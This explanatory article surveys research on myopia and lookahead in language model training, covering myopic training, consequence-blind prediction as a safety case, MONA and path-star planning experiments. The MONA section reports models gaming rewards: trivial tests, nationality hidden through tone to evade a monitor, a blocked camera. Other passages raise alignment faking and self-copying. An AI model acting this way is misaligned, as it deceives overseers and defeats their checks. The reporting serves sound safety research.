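A cognitively myopic model doesn't consider the future. Likelihood training doesn't produce such models by design, because lookahead often improves the present prediction, even without off-diagonal terms. For instance, working out how the opponent could reply helps a model predict a strong player's next chess move.

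A value-myopic model has only the goal of predicting the next token accurately. janus argues that training a transformer doesn't encourage this either, because gradients flow back through attention. janus predicts that a model will use much of its computation for later tokens when the next one is easy to predict, and cites the research that introduced ROME, a method for editing the facts stored in a model. It found that models retrieve facts about a noun as soon as the noun appears. After "The Eiffel Tower", a model begins to retrieve the tower's location, although the next word is almost certainly "is". This fits pre-caching but doesn't establish it. The location could instead be a breadcrumb, since it could also help a little in predicting the next word, which might be "in".

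The third kind is consequence-blindness, in which a model chooses its output without regard to the output's effects. Pretraining on human text is consequence-blind because the text already exists and the model's predictions can't change it.

In a comment on the post, Caspar Oesterheld distinguished the three with a toy model that predicts $z_1$ from an input $x$, then predicts $z_2$ from $x$ and $z_1$. A shared component, $f$, interprets $x$. A second component, $g_1$, uses the output of $f$ to predict $z_1$, and a third, $g_2$, uses the output of $f$ and the true $z_1$ to predict $z_2$.

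Suppose that $z_1$ is the $x$-th Fibonacci number and $z_2$ the next one, and that $g_1$ is large enough to compute $z_1$ but $g_2$ is not. For $x = 10$, the targets are 55 and 89. In principle, $g_1$ could help $g_2$ by outputting 55.0000000000034, which hides the previous Fibonacci number, 34, in distant decimal places. Then $g_2$ would only have to add 34 to 55. Training won't produce this trick, because $g_2$ receives the true 55 from the data. Even if $g_2$ received the output of $g_1$, training would update $g_1$ using only the loss on $z_1$, which the extra digits increase. But $g_1$ need not be cognitively myopic, because training will teach it to work out $z_2$ if predicting $z_1$ requires that.

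The shared component $f$ is different because both losses update it. If $f$ is too small to serve both predictions fully, training will sacrifice some accuracy on $z_1$ to improve $z_2$, so $f$ isn't value-myopic. Another commenter, David Krueger, asked whether this would happen with unlimited capacity. Oesterheld thought not, and the likelihood optimum supports this because it gets every next-token probability right at once. A transformer's hidden states resemble $f$. Its final output at each position resembles $g_1$, because no later position uses that output under teacher forcing.

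Even $f$ remains consequence-blind as long as $g_2$ receives the true $z_1$. Oesterheld pointed out that if $g_2$ instead received the output of $g_1$ during training, and gradients could pass through it, training would push $f$ to make $g_1$ do calculations that help with $z_2$.

Reinforcement learning on written reasoning feeds a model's output back into its input, though the reward assigns the credit. A later commenter on *How LLMs are and are not myopic* concluded that training OpenAI's o1 on outcomes is not consequence-blind, because each token of its reasoning becomes input that later computation can use.

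### The safety case for consequence-blindness

Many worries about advanced AI concern instrumental goals, which an agent pursues because they help it achieve something else. An agent with almost any aim might resist shutdown, gather resources, or pretend to share its developers' aims until it is free to act on its own. Each of these involves choosing an output for its effects. According to janus, training that never rewards an output for its effects gives a model no instrumental reason to behave in these ways.

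Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) develop this idea into a formal safety argument in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They want to build a predictor that estimates the probability of statements about the world, and they require its training to be consequence-invariant. This means that the objective, the update rule and the choice of which saved version to keep must not favour a predictor because of what happens when people use its answers.

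They also express the requirement as a symmetry. If two futures are equally likely given the past, such as the two results of a fair coin toss, then swapping their labels throughout the predictor's questions must not change the score the objective gives the predictor. An objective that rewarded a predictor for bringing about heads would fail, because after the swap it would have to reward tails.

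A theorem bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor by multiplying two quantities. The first is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any one level of loss, before training has favoured any of them. The second is the factor by which training can raise that share. For illustration, if one predictor in a million is dangerous and training makes such predictors at most 100 times as common, the probability is at most one in 10,000. The theorem assumes a limit on the second quantity. Consequence-invariance makes this assumption more plausible because nothing in the training signal directly selects for danger, but dangerous predictors could happen to share features that training favours.

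Bengio and colleagues don't extend this assurance to ordinary language models. Their design doesn't start from a pretrained language model, and its training data separate facts from records of what somebody said. They take these precautions because they think training a model to imitate human text plausibly teaches it to imitate human drives.

### What consequence-blind training leaves open

A consequence-blind predictor can still write what a planner would write. If the text so far comes from someone seeking power, the most likely continuation may be that person's next move. janus notes that such a move would be aimed at gaining power for the simulated character, not for the predictor. This distinction matters for understanding the model, but less for anyone affected by it. If the model can run commands and copies itself to another server, the result is the same whether the goal was the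 character's or the predictor's. *AI Safety* (2026) suggests that imitation of human drives could explain cases in which models broke safety rules to protect other AI systems, even though doing so didn't advance the user's goal.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) is more hopeful, arguing that developers can avoid much of the danger by giving a predictor contexts that lead it to predict human text rather than the output of a malign AI. It also considers predictors the easiest known case of getting a model to adopt the aim of its training, because prediction is such a simple aim.

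Imitation also makes steering hard to interpret. In 2022, two researchers gave OpenAI's InstructGPT models over 1,000 prompts, each asking for a random choice between options with neutral labels such as "A" and "B". When one option contained offensive or false text, three of the four models noticeably favoured the other option's label. The base GPT-3 models stayed close to even. The researchers first thought the models were anticipating what they would have to write after the label. They later realised that a model might simply avoid a label next to offensive text in the prompt. A commenter also pointed out that a pure predictor would steer in the same way after a prompt describing an AI that never says anything offensive.

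The researchers also learned that most of these InstructGPT models had not gone through reinforcement learning. OpenAI had fine-tuned them on human demonstrations and on the model outputs that human labellers had rated highest. This is still next-token training, but partly on text that a model wrote and people selected. Teacher forcing on such text can have the same optimum as training on a reward, as with the weighted collection of accountant sentences. If labellers kept only the sentences containing "a bookkeeper", the probability of "a" would rise because of the noun that followed it, although no gradient passes through a sampled token. So whether training is consequence-blind depends on where the text came from as well as on the loss formula.

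janus raises a similar concern about pretraining, since more and more of the text available for it comes from language models. One commenter objected that a model learning from another model's text is not predicting itself. That is a fair point, and if a model trained on its own output with no selection at all, the average update would be zero at first, as it is in the policy gradient when every reward is 1. But people probably share the outputs they like more often than the ones they don't, which makes the text that reaches the web a selected sample.

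Forecasts can affect the world more directly. *Non-myopia stories*, a forum post on how models might become less short-sighted than their training, points out that a system rewarded for accurate predictions has an incentive to steer events if its predictions influence them. Suppose an event becomes exactly as likely as the published forecast, anywhere between 25% and 75%. Forecasts of 50% and 75% would both match the event's actual probability, but the average loss is 0.693 nats for the 50% forecast and only 0.562 for the 75% forecast. Training on the results would favour the 75% forecast. Bengio and colleagues rule this out by fixing the dataset before training starts and using later observations only as ordinary data for a new training run.

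Finally, a short-sighted objective may still produce a far-sighted model. *Non-myopia stories* calls a model "myopic" if it cares only about the current training episode, and describes an AI that earns reward for the stamps it collects each day. "Collect stamps" is a simpler goal than "collect stamps until midnight", so training might instil the simpler one. Developers might also train 100 such systems and replace the worst 50 with copies of the best every 50 days. This would favour systems that gave up stamps today to get more tomorrow, even if no single update did. The post also describes a model that comes to care about the future and then behaves well in training so that training won't change its goals.

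Most of these possibilities are speculative, but Krueger and colleagues have shown the effect of an outer round of selection in small experiments. In these, a system plays a prisoner's dilemma against its future self, where cooperating lowers the present reward and raises the next one. Adding the outer round sometimes led systems to cooperate. One form of Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, also sometimes led to cooperation, even when it was set to count only the immediate reward.

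*Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test* proposes giving this game to pretrained language models. Explaining the goal in a prompt would make the result hard to interpret, because a model might cooperate by imitating people. The post's preferred method is to fine-tune the model on the game with reinforcement learning that counts only immediate reward, and it describes failure as fairly strong evidence that the model is malign. That seems too strong, because Q-learning can fail the test without any pretraining. Fine-tuning a randomly initialised network in the same way would help show whether the cooperation came from pretraining or from the fine-tuning method.

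## Experiments that cut off credit from later steps

Likelihood training credits early computation, through hidden states, for its effect on later predictions. Outcome reward also credits a model's earlier output for what happens later. Researchers have blocked each kind of credit and compared the results with ordinary training. Blocking gradients through hidden states tests whether a network prepares internally for later predictions. Blocking credit from later rewards tests whether reinforcement learning still produces strategies whose rewards come several steps later.

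### Myopic training

In 2024, Wu and colleagues trained transformers with a method they call myopic training. Each position could still read the hidden states of earlier positions, but its loss sent no gradient back into those states, which removes the off-diagonal terms from the gradient. The model can still learn how to use the past, because the present loss still trains the weights that convert earlier hidden states into a form the present position can read.

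A myopic model can't learn to pre-cache, but it can leave breadcrumbs. It can also look ahead when that helps it predict the next token, as working out the noun does in the accountant sentence. Myopic training therefore tests only for pre-caching, and a model could do well under it while still looking ahead a lot.

A myopic solution is a set of parameters $\tilde{\theta}$ that gives the best present predictions when the computation at earlier positions is held fixed:

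$$
\tilde{\theta} \in \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i(\tilde{\theta}, \dots, \tilde{\theta}, \theta)
$$

The last argument of $\ell_i$ stands for the parameters at position $i$, and the others stand for the parameters at earlier positions. The myopia gap is the loss of the best myopic solution minus the lowest loss the network can reach without the restriction. A large gap means the network needs pre-caching to do well.

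The local myopia bonus measures something about one trained model, with parameters $\theta^*$:

$$
\hat{c}(\theta^*) = \max_{\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[\ell_i(\theta^*, \dots, \theta^*) - \ell_i(\theta^*, \dots, \theta^*, \theta)\right]
$$

The bonus is how much the model's predictions could improve if each position kept the hidden states from earlier positions but stopped preparing for later ones. A large bonus means that the model gives up present accuracy to help later positions. A small bonus is harder to interpret, because a model with spare capacity could prepare for later positions without losing present accuracy.

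### A task that requires preparation

Wu and colleagues first built a task in which pre-caching should help a great deal. At each position $n$, the model receives a random number $x_n$ and a coin flip $z_n$, which is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. It has to output

$$
y_n = z_n \sum_{i=1}^{10} \sin(10\,x_{n-i}) + (1 - z_n)\,x_n.
$$

When the coin gives 0, the model only has to repeat the current number. When it gives 1, the model needs a sine for each of the previous ten numbers. A two-layer network can do this easily by computing $\sin(10x_n)$ in its first layer at position $n$ and adding up the stored sines in its second layer at later positions. But $\sin(10x_n)$ is useless for the output at position $n$, so myopic training does not reward computing it there. A myopic model has to compute all ten sines together in its last layer, which is much harder.

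The table gives the error of two-layer transformers after training on 30 million sequences, divided by $p$ to make the rows comparable. A model that always answers zero scores 1.26.

| Probability $p$ | Ordinary training | Myopic training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.096 | 1.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.016 | 0.97 |
| 0.3 | 0.003 | 1.03 |
| 1 | 0.007 | 1.26 |

The myopic models barely learned the task. To check that the ordinary models were pre-caching, Wu and colleagues fitted linear probes, which are simple formulas that estimate a quantity from the hidden states. After the first layer, the probes could recover only the sine for the current number, but after the second they could also recover those for earlier numbers, as the two-step method predicts. The probes couldn't have computed the sines themselves, because $x_n$ and $\sin(10x_n)$ have almost no linear relationship. The model computed each sine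 even at $p = 0.01$, when there is a 90% chance that no later position will use it.

Multiplication gave a similar result. A network the size of the smallest GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, multiplied four-digit numbers by eight-digit numbers with 99% accuracy after ordinary training and 26% after myopic training. The researchers also padded five-digit numbers with zeros to ten digits, which gave the network extra positions for computation before answering. The ordinary model improved, while the myopic model's accuracy on products of two five-digit numbers fell from 39% to 5%. Wu and colleagues suggest that myopic training gave the model no incentive to use the extra positions and that the longer input made the relevant digits harder to find.

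These experiments show that likelihood training, without a reward for the whole sequence, can teach a network to compute something useless for predicting the next token because it may help predict later ones.

### How much language models prepare

On ordinary text, the effect was much smaller. Wu and colleagues trained the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 architecture from scratch on 4.6 million 64-token sequences from the MS MARCO text collection. They also trained a version that received only the current token as input.

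| Training | Loss per token |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| Myopic, with past hidden states from the ordinary model | 3.26 |
| No access to the past | 5.33 |

The estimated myopia gap is 0.12 nats, so the myopic model typically gave the true next token about 11% less probability. But access to earlier positions lowered the ordinary model's loss by 2.05 nats, and the myopic model still got 94% of that benefit. Most of what the ordinary model used from earlier positions must therefore have been breadcrumbs, or at least information that breadcrumbs could replace. On text from books, the myopic model was slightly better at the start of a sequence, where there is little past to use, and fell behind as the sequence went on.

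The third row shows the estimated local myopia bonus. A new network took its past hidden states from the frozen ordinary model and learned only to predict the next token. Its advantage over the ordinary model was 0.02, so the ordinary model was losing little next-token accuracy by preparing for later tokens.

Larger models seemed to rely more on pre-caching. Wu and colleagues trained models from Pythia, a family of open language models for research, with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. From 70 million parameters upward, the gap between ordinary and myopic training grew with size. They concluded that pre-caching was no longer negligible in the largest model. But in saved checkpoints from the original training of the 410-million-parameter model, the part of the gradient that improves present predictions was consistently larger than the part that improves later ones.

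The Pythia result is weaker evidence than the GPT-2 one. The runs started from pretrained checkpoints, because the 10 million sequences they used were too few to train the larger models from scratch. These checkpoints had already learned with the full gradient, so they may have kept pre-cached features that a myopic model would never have developed, which would make the measured gap too small. But the gap could also appear to grow with size just because larger models took longer to adjust to the new training rule. The sequences were only 64 tokens long, so the experiment couldn't detect preparation for anything further away, such as the end of a long proof.

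janus reports a similar trend in earlier informal experiments at Conjecture, an AI safety company. Researchers there trained four ordinary and four myopic transformers with 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, tuning the training settings separately for each kind. Myopia hurt performance only slightly at the smallest size and more at larger ones. The researchers published no numbers, and janus warns against treating the experiments as strong evidence. Still, their agreement with the Pythia results makes it less likely that the trend in Pythia comes only from its pretrained starting points.

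### Later work on preparation

The Pythia runs date from 2024, and even the largest model is now small. Two follow-ups from 2026 examined more closely how preparation arises, but neither used myopic training on a larger model.

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, add a third explanation for features that don't help predict the next token, which they call circuit sharing. A transformer uses the same parameters at every position, so a feature it learns because it helps at some positions may also appear at others where it has no immediate use. Finding such a feature in a trained model therefore isn't enough to establish pre-caching.

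Rofin and colleagues tested the explanations on a network that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Some squares have no effect on which moves are legal next, but the network still represented them, though less well than the others. To find out why, they repeated the training run exactly and measured how much each part of the gradient moved the network towards its final representation. For these squares, the contribution from the next prediction was indistinguishable from zero. Pre-caching contributed something, and circuit sharing apparently contributed more.

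Rofin and colleagues also trained very small language models on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. The myopic models had an average loss of 3.29, against 2.53 for the ordinary ones. This gap of 0.76 is six times the one in GPT-2, although the networks were far smaller, so the gap depends on more than size. The training data and the method also differed. Rofin and colleagues blocked the gradient at a later point in the attention calculation, so later losses also couldn't train the weights that prepare earlier hidden states for reading. This left their models less able to use the past, and some of the gap may come from that rather than from the lack of pre-caching. Even so, the myopic models represented grammatical features such as parts of speech about as well as the ordinary ones.

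Rofin and colleagues then looked for a link between pre-caching and lookahead in Gemma 2 2B, an open Google model. They removed about 14,500 features one at a time and compared the effect on later predictions with the effect on the next one. They also trained a linear map that uses a hidden state to predict tokens up to five places further ahead. The features that mattered mainly for later predictions contributed less to this map than the others. Rofin and colleagues take this as strong evidence for breadcrumbs. It suggests that the upcoming words researchers can read from hidden states are mostly by-products of predicting the next one. But it is weaker evidence against pre-caching in general, because an intermediate result can be useful later without revealing which word comes next. Many of the features with unusually strong effects on later predictions involved code or formal structure,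 where intermediate results are common.

In *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026) tested instead whether preparing for later tokens interferes with predicting the next one. They gave a transformer two computation steps for each token, one to store information for later positions and one to predict the next token, and kept all the gradients. They trained models of 53 million to 1.68 billion parameters from scratch, on sequences of up to 4,096 tokens. The separated models had a lower loss than a standard transformer at every size, and the gap grew from 0.042 to 0.068.

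The control runs suggest that this growth comes from the extra computation, so it isn't further evidence that preparation matters more in larger models. In these runs, Monea and colleagues trained models that had the extra computation step but did both jobs in it. The separated models beat them by about 0.02 at every size. The two jobs do seem to compete, but the effect is small and roughly constant over this range. The gap is close in size to the local myopia bonus that Wu and colleagues found in GPT-2, although the two experiments measure different things.

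### Reinforcement learning without credit from later steps

The closest counterpart for reward is MONA, a Google DeepMind method (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) meant to prevent reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want. It mainly targets hacks that take several steps, because each step may look harmless to a human overseer.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a step earns credit for its own reward and for all the rewards that follow. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", replaces the later rewards with an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be:

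$$
\text{ordinary: } r_i + r_{i+1} + \dots + r_T \qquad\qquad \text{MONA: } r^I_i + r^A_i
$$

Here $r^I_i$ is the immediate reward for step $i$, and $r^A_i$ is the overseer's approval. The overseer has to judge the step without seeing what it led to. The model can still learn to take steps that help later, but only if the overseer can understand why they would.

In MONA, a step is a whole turn, such as a complete reply. MONA cuts credit between turns, but all the tokens within a turn still share the credit for its reward. RLHF that scores one reply at a time already works in much the same way. This gives some support to the forum writer who accepted RLHF but worried about reinforcement learning on hard, open-ended problems, though the writer gave a different reason.

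Farquhar and colleagues compared the methods in three environments. Two of them used Gemini 1.5 Flash and had two-step episodes. Both methods received the same rewards and differed only in whether the second step's reward also gave credit to the first step.

In the programming environment, the model wrote tests for a problem and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, but not on how thoroughly they covered the problem. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to write correct but trivial tests, such as tests that all had the same answer, which made it easy to write code that passed. This model's measured reward was high, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward but wrote better code.

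In the loan environment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right decision perfectly, while the applicant's finances predicted it only 70% of the time. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of the rewritten text. It described an English applicant's finances more doubtfully than those of a Welsh applicant with identical figures, then used the tone to decide. When the researchers changed only the nationality, the model's performance dropped sharply. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect its performance.

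The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid on which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. Agents that optimised over many steps learned to block the camera with a box and then push both boxes in for a double reward. An agent trained with MONA pushed in one box, as intended.

Because the rewards in the two language-model environments were the same under both methods, the difference must come from how credit was assigned across steps. Farquhar and colleagues also confirmed that in the programming environment the MONA models tried multi-step hacks during training but didn't learn them. This is good evidence that outcome reward can select for behaviour whose benefit comes several steps later, but much weaker evidence of planning inside the network. Suppose the model writes easy tests in some attempts by chance. Its code then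 passes more often, and the policy gradient makes easy tests more likely. While writing the tests, the model need not represent the code it will write, or even that it will write any.

Cutting credit from later steps does not guarantee a short-sighted model, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge. A model may already tend to hack rewards because of earlier training. MONA removes only the incentive that comes from later credit, so it does not prevent hacks that fit within a single step, such as code that lists the expected answers to the tests.

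MONA also prevents the model from learning good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand, as well as bad ones. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played in 2016 and expert players first took for a mistake. A program trained with MONA would have had great difficulty finding it, because no human overseer would have approved. They therefore don't recommend the method for current systems, whose hacks developers can usually still detect and correct.

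Much depends on where the approval comes from. In one variation of the loan experiment, the researchers based approval on the decision a frozen copy of the model made after reading the summary. The hidden signals came back, because the summary again earned credit for the decision that followed.

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced the ideal overseer with one learned from examples. Heath first checked the data from the original neural-network runs, in which ordinary reinforcement learning ended with a hacking rate of 91.5%, while MONA never hacked and showed the intended behaviour 99.9% of the time. With the best learned overseer, the agent also never hacked, but it showed the intended behaviour only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained the agent for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and attributes the failures to too little training. An agent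 that rarely completes the task has had little chance to discover the hack, so this result doesn't yet show that a learned overseer would be safe.

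## A planning task that next-token training fails to learn

In the sine task, likelihood training taught a network to prepare for predictions it might never have to make. Bachmann and Nagarajan built a task on which likelihood training fails completely, although a person could easily solve it with a pencil. A model that solved the task would also have the lowest possible likelihood loss, so the failure tests the last step of the argument, the assumption that training strengthens whatever its objective rewards.

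### Finding the right arm of a star

The task uses a graph, a set of numbered nodes with arrows between them. Several arms of equal length lead out from one start node, a layout Bachmann and Nagarajan call a path-star graph. The model has to write the path from the start to a goal at the end of one arm. The graph below has three arms of four nodes each, counting the start.

```
        ┌──→  4 ──→ 22 ──→  9
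   17 ──┼──→ 31 ──→  8 ──→ 40   (goal)
        └──→ 12 ──→ 35 ──→  6
```

The model doesn't see the drawing. It receives the nine arrows as pairs of numbers in random order, followed by the start and the goal:

> 8 40, 17 12, 22 9, 35 6, 17 4, 31 8, 4 22, 17 31, 12 35. Start 17, goal 40.

The right answer is 17, 31, 8, 40. Every graph has new random numbers, so the model has to learn a general method.

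The model has only one decision to make, at the start, 17, where three arrows lead out and it must pick the one to 31. The easiest method is to work backwards from the goal, 40. The only pair ending in 40 begins with 8, and the only pair ending in 8 begins with 31, which comes straight after 17. The model has to trace this path backwards internally before it writes 31, so the task requires lookahead.

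The likelihood objective rewards this lookahead. A model that picks an arm at random and gets every other node right has an average loss of $\log 3$, or about 1.10 nats, per path, while one that also finds the right arm has a loss of zero.

### The Clever Hans cheat

Under teacher forcing, the model's input includes the true path up to the node it is predicting. When it predicts 8, the input contains 17 and 31, so it can find the pair that begins with 31 and copy the other number. It can predict 40 from 8 in the same way, and neither lookup uses the goal.

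Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof. In fact, the horse stopped tapping when it noticed its trainer's involuntary cues.

The cheat doesn't work for 31, the first node after the start, because three pairs begin with 17. But once the model has learned the cheat, it predicts the other nodes so well that their losses are close to zero and provide almost no gradient. Only the loss on 31 is left to train the model to trace the path backwards.

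Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that one node is too little to learn from. Suppose that tracing the path takes $l$ steps, and that at each step the network could use any of $|\mathcal{C}|$ simple operations, such as finding a number in the list and outputting the number a certain distance before it. If even one operation is wrong, the trace ends at an unrelated node and the model does no better than guessing. An almost correct method therefore has the same loss as a hopeless one, and gradient descent gets no hint of which way to go. The learner has to search through

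$$
|\mathcal{C}|^{\,l}
$$

combinations. With ten operations and four steps, there are 10,000. With feedback after each step, the learner could find each operation separately, in at most 40 trials.

The rest of the path could have provided that feedback. In the example, 8 is one step back from the goal and 31 is two steps back, so learning to find 8 from the goal would help the model learn to find 31. But the cheat gives the model an easier way to predict 8, so it doesn't need to learn to work back from the goal.

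Bachmann and Nagarajan say they haven't formally proved their account, and the argument depends on its assumptions. If a network tended to repeat the same operation at every step, it would have only $|\mathcal{C}|$ possibilities to try. Very short arms are also easy, because when an arm has only three nodes, the first node after the start is the one before the goal.

### What the models learned

For each graph shape, Bachmann and Nagarajan trained networks on 200,000 graphs and tested them on new graphs of the same shape. They used a small transformer trained from scratch, a pretrained GPT-2 Large, and a network with Mamba, a recurrent alternative to the transformer. The table gives the percentage of test graphs for which each network wrote the whole path correctly. Every arm has five nodes, counting the start.

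| Training | Network | 2 arms | 5 arms | 10 arms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing | Small transformer | 49.8 | 19.1 | 8.1 |
| | GPT-2 Large | 48.9 | 19.4 | 10.3 |
| | Mamba | 48.5 | 20.2 | 9.3 |
| Teacher forcing, path reversed | Small transformer | 99.7 | 100 | 99.8 |
| | GPT-2 Large | 99.9 | 99.6 | 99.8 |
| | Mamba | 98.5 | 99.1 | 99.5 |
| Teacherless | Small transformer | 99.9 | 0 | 0 |
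| | GPT-2 Large | 99.9 | 99.0 | 97.8 |
| | Mamba | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With ordinary teacher forcing, accuracy was close to $1/d$ for a graph with $d$ arms, which is what choosing an arm at random would give. The networks had fitted their training graphs perfectly, and training some of them for up to 500 passes through the data didn't help.

To check for the cheat, the researchers gave the networks a random neighbour of the start as the first step. On graphs with up to ten arms, the networks followed that neighbour's arm to its end 96% to 100% of the time, whether or not it led to the goal.

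In the reversed version, the networks learned to write the path from the goal back to the start. Finding each node then takes a single lookup, and ordinary next-token training worked almost perfectly. The networks could therefore learn the lookups that the backward method needs, at least when they could write down each result.

Teacherless training instead replaces the path in the input with a row of identical placeholder tokens, so the network has to predict every node from the graph, the start and the goal. GPT-2 Large learned to do this on graphs with up to ten arms of five nodes each. It became accurate first on the nodes nearest the goal, which suggests it was learning to work backwards. To get the first node right, it had to compute the rest of the path internally, which is substantial lookahead. But the method is hard to train. The smaller networks mostly couldn't fit even the training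 data, and GPT-2 Large failed on graphs with 20 arms of five nodes and with two arms of 20 nodes.

Bachmann and Nagarajan also trained GPT-2 Large to predict only the first node after the start. Its accuracy was still near chance, at 50.2% for two arms and 18.9% for five, so the first node is hard to learn by itself even without the cheat. Training on the other nodes could have helped, but the cheat lets the network predict them without learning how to find the first.

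They suspect that something similar happens with stories. Suppose a character betrays a friend and later turns out to be a double agent. The author planned the revelation before writing the betrayal, but a model can predict much of the revelation from the events before it. The model might then never learn that the later event explains the earlier one, and so write arbitrary twists that it has to justify afterwards. They say it is unclear whether the failure extends to ordinary text. They also tested a more familiar task, three-digit addition. Teacherless training needed fewer examples than ordinary training, and reversing the digits of the answer reduced the number further.

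### Replies to the result

*The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models* (Frydenlund, 2024) reproduced the failure with two million training graphs per shape. None of the 11 runs succeeded at any number of arms from two to five. Every run succeeded on a simplified version that kept the pairs from each arm together in order and put the question before the graph, but this version allows a trivial solution because the first node is always the same distance before the goal in the list.

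Overfitting also contributed to the problem. With 100 possible node numbers, even two arms of five nodes allow more than $10^{18}$ combinations of graph and goal, so the training data almost never contain the same graph with two different goals. A network can therefore fit the data through accidental associations between the goal and other numbers. Frydenlund countered this by adding copies of each graph with a different goal.

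Standard left-to-right language models overfitted less with these copies but still never solved the shuffled task. Encoder-decoder models, which can read the whole graph in both directions before writing the path from left to right, sometimes solved it. At best, they succeeded in five of 11 runs, on graphs with three arms and with ordinary teacher forcing on the path. Frydenlund also proved that a standard left-to-right transformer can represent a solution, so the difficulty for these models is in learning it.

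In the follow-up, Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, got standard left-to-right models to learn the task. More data alone did not achieve this. Plain training failed even on graphs of nine nodes with 100 million fresh examples, 500 times as many as Bachmann and Nagarajan had used. But several modest changes worked on small graphs:

- randomly masking or replacing some of the true path in the model's input;
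- mixing graphs whose arms have different lengths;
- naming a node partway along the arm as the goal;
- training on branching trees and testing on path-star graphs.

According to Frydenlund, these changes work because each gives the model easier versions of the same problem. If the goal is two steps from the start, the model only has to trace back once, and it can build on that to reach a goal three steps away. This provides the step-by-step feedback that the exponential search lacks. Several of the changes leave the cheat available, so preventing it isn't necessary.

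None of the methods worked reliably as the arms became longer or more numerous. The results also depended on details unrelated to planning. When Frydenlund tried goals partway along the arm in a setting close to the original, with a fixed dataset and the question after the graph, only three of 20 runs succeeded.

One experiment in the follow-up raises the question of whether the path-star task tests planning at all. Before giving the path, the models had to list the first and last node of every arm in sorted order, which required following each arm but not choosing one. They learned to find and sort the nodes at one end but usually couldn't match them with the nodes at the other, and only four of 80 runs solved the task. Frydenlund concludes that the difficulty is reconstructing an arm from shuffled pairs, not planning.

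That seems right if planning means choosing between options. But to predict the first node, the model has to look ahead by reconstructing the arm, so the task still shows that next-token training can fail to produce lookahead. The experiment does weaken the case for generalizing from this task to stories or proofs, which rarely present their structure as a shuffled list.

### Larger models and memorised graphs

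A larger pretrained model can learn some of these graphs with ordinary next-token prediction. In *Looking beyond the next token*, Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained three pretrained models this way on 200,000 examples per graph shape. A Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters and a Llama model with 1 billion did no better than chance, like GPT-2. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model perfectly solved graphs with two or five arms of five nodes each, but did no better than chance on graphs with 20 arms of five nodes or two arms of ten.

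Thankaraj and colleagues suggest that the larger model may be better at pre-caching, as we would expect from Wu and colleagues' results. It may also have learned something about path-finding in pretraining, a caveat that Bachmann and Nagarajan had raised. One successful model is not enough to distinguish these explanations.

Storing the graph in the model's parameters makes a much bigger difference. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) used one fixed graph of up to 50,000 nodes. They trained transformers and Mamba networks on its individual arrows, in both directions, and on the complete paths for 75% of the arms. They then gave the networks the ends of the other arms and asked for the paths. The networks often succeeded, with up to 100% accuracy on the first node, even when the researchers removed the loss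 on every later node of the path.

According to the exponential-search argument, learning the first node alone should have been hopeless, because some of these paths were up to ten steps long. Noroozizadeh and colleagues found that the networks had avoided the search. Each node has an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it inside the network, and nodes on the same arm had acquired similar embeddings. A network could therefore find the right first node by picking the neighbour of the start whose embedding best matched the goal's. When the researchers froze the embeddings so that training couldn't change them, the networks failed.

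The arrangement appeared even when the networks trained only on single arrows, so next-token training on pairs of neighbouring nodes had produced information about nodes many steps apart. Noroozizadeh and colleagues trace this to a natural tendency of gradient descent in a simpler model, but they don't yet have a full explanation for transformers. The method doesn't carry over to the original task, because every prompt there contains a new graph and the network can't build up embeddings for it over many training steps.

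### Predicting several tokens at once

Other researchers have tried to encourage lookahead by changing what the model predicts. In multi-token prediction, the best-known approach, the model learns at each position to predict several upcoming tokens as well as the next one. Thankaraj and colleagues credit a 2024 paper by Fabian Gloeckle and others, and the DeepSeek-V3 technical report, with showing that it works at scale. In the example graph, predicting two nodes ahead from 17 means predicting 8 without seeing 31, so the model can't use the cheat for that prediction.

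Multi-token prediction did not always solve the path-star task. In *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025), small models trained this way failed on graphs with five arms and a path length of five, even with four prediction heads (the parts of the network that output the predictions). A variant based on DeepSeek's design also failed. The only method with perfect accuracy on these graphs trained the model to predict the order in which tokens would appear, without requiring it to predict the exact token at each later position. Frydenlund had similarly found that a loss that ranked the nodes of the path by how soon they would come worked better than one that treated them as an unordered set.

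A more thorough change is to train the model to predict tokens in any order. Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *The Factorization Curse*, hid a random fraction of each text, from almost none to all of it, and trained a network to predict the hidden tokens from the visible ones. They call this training factorisation-agnostic because the chain rule can factor a text's probability in any order, and the training isn't tied to a particular one. They mainly wanted to fix the "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned "Paris is the capital of France" may fail to name the capital of France when asked.

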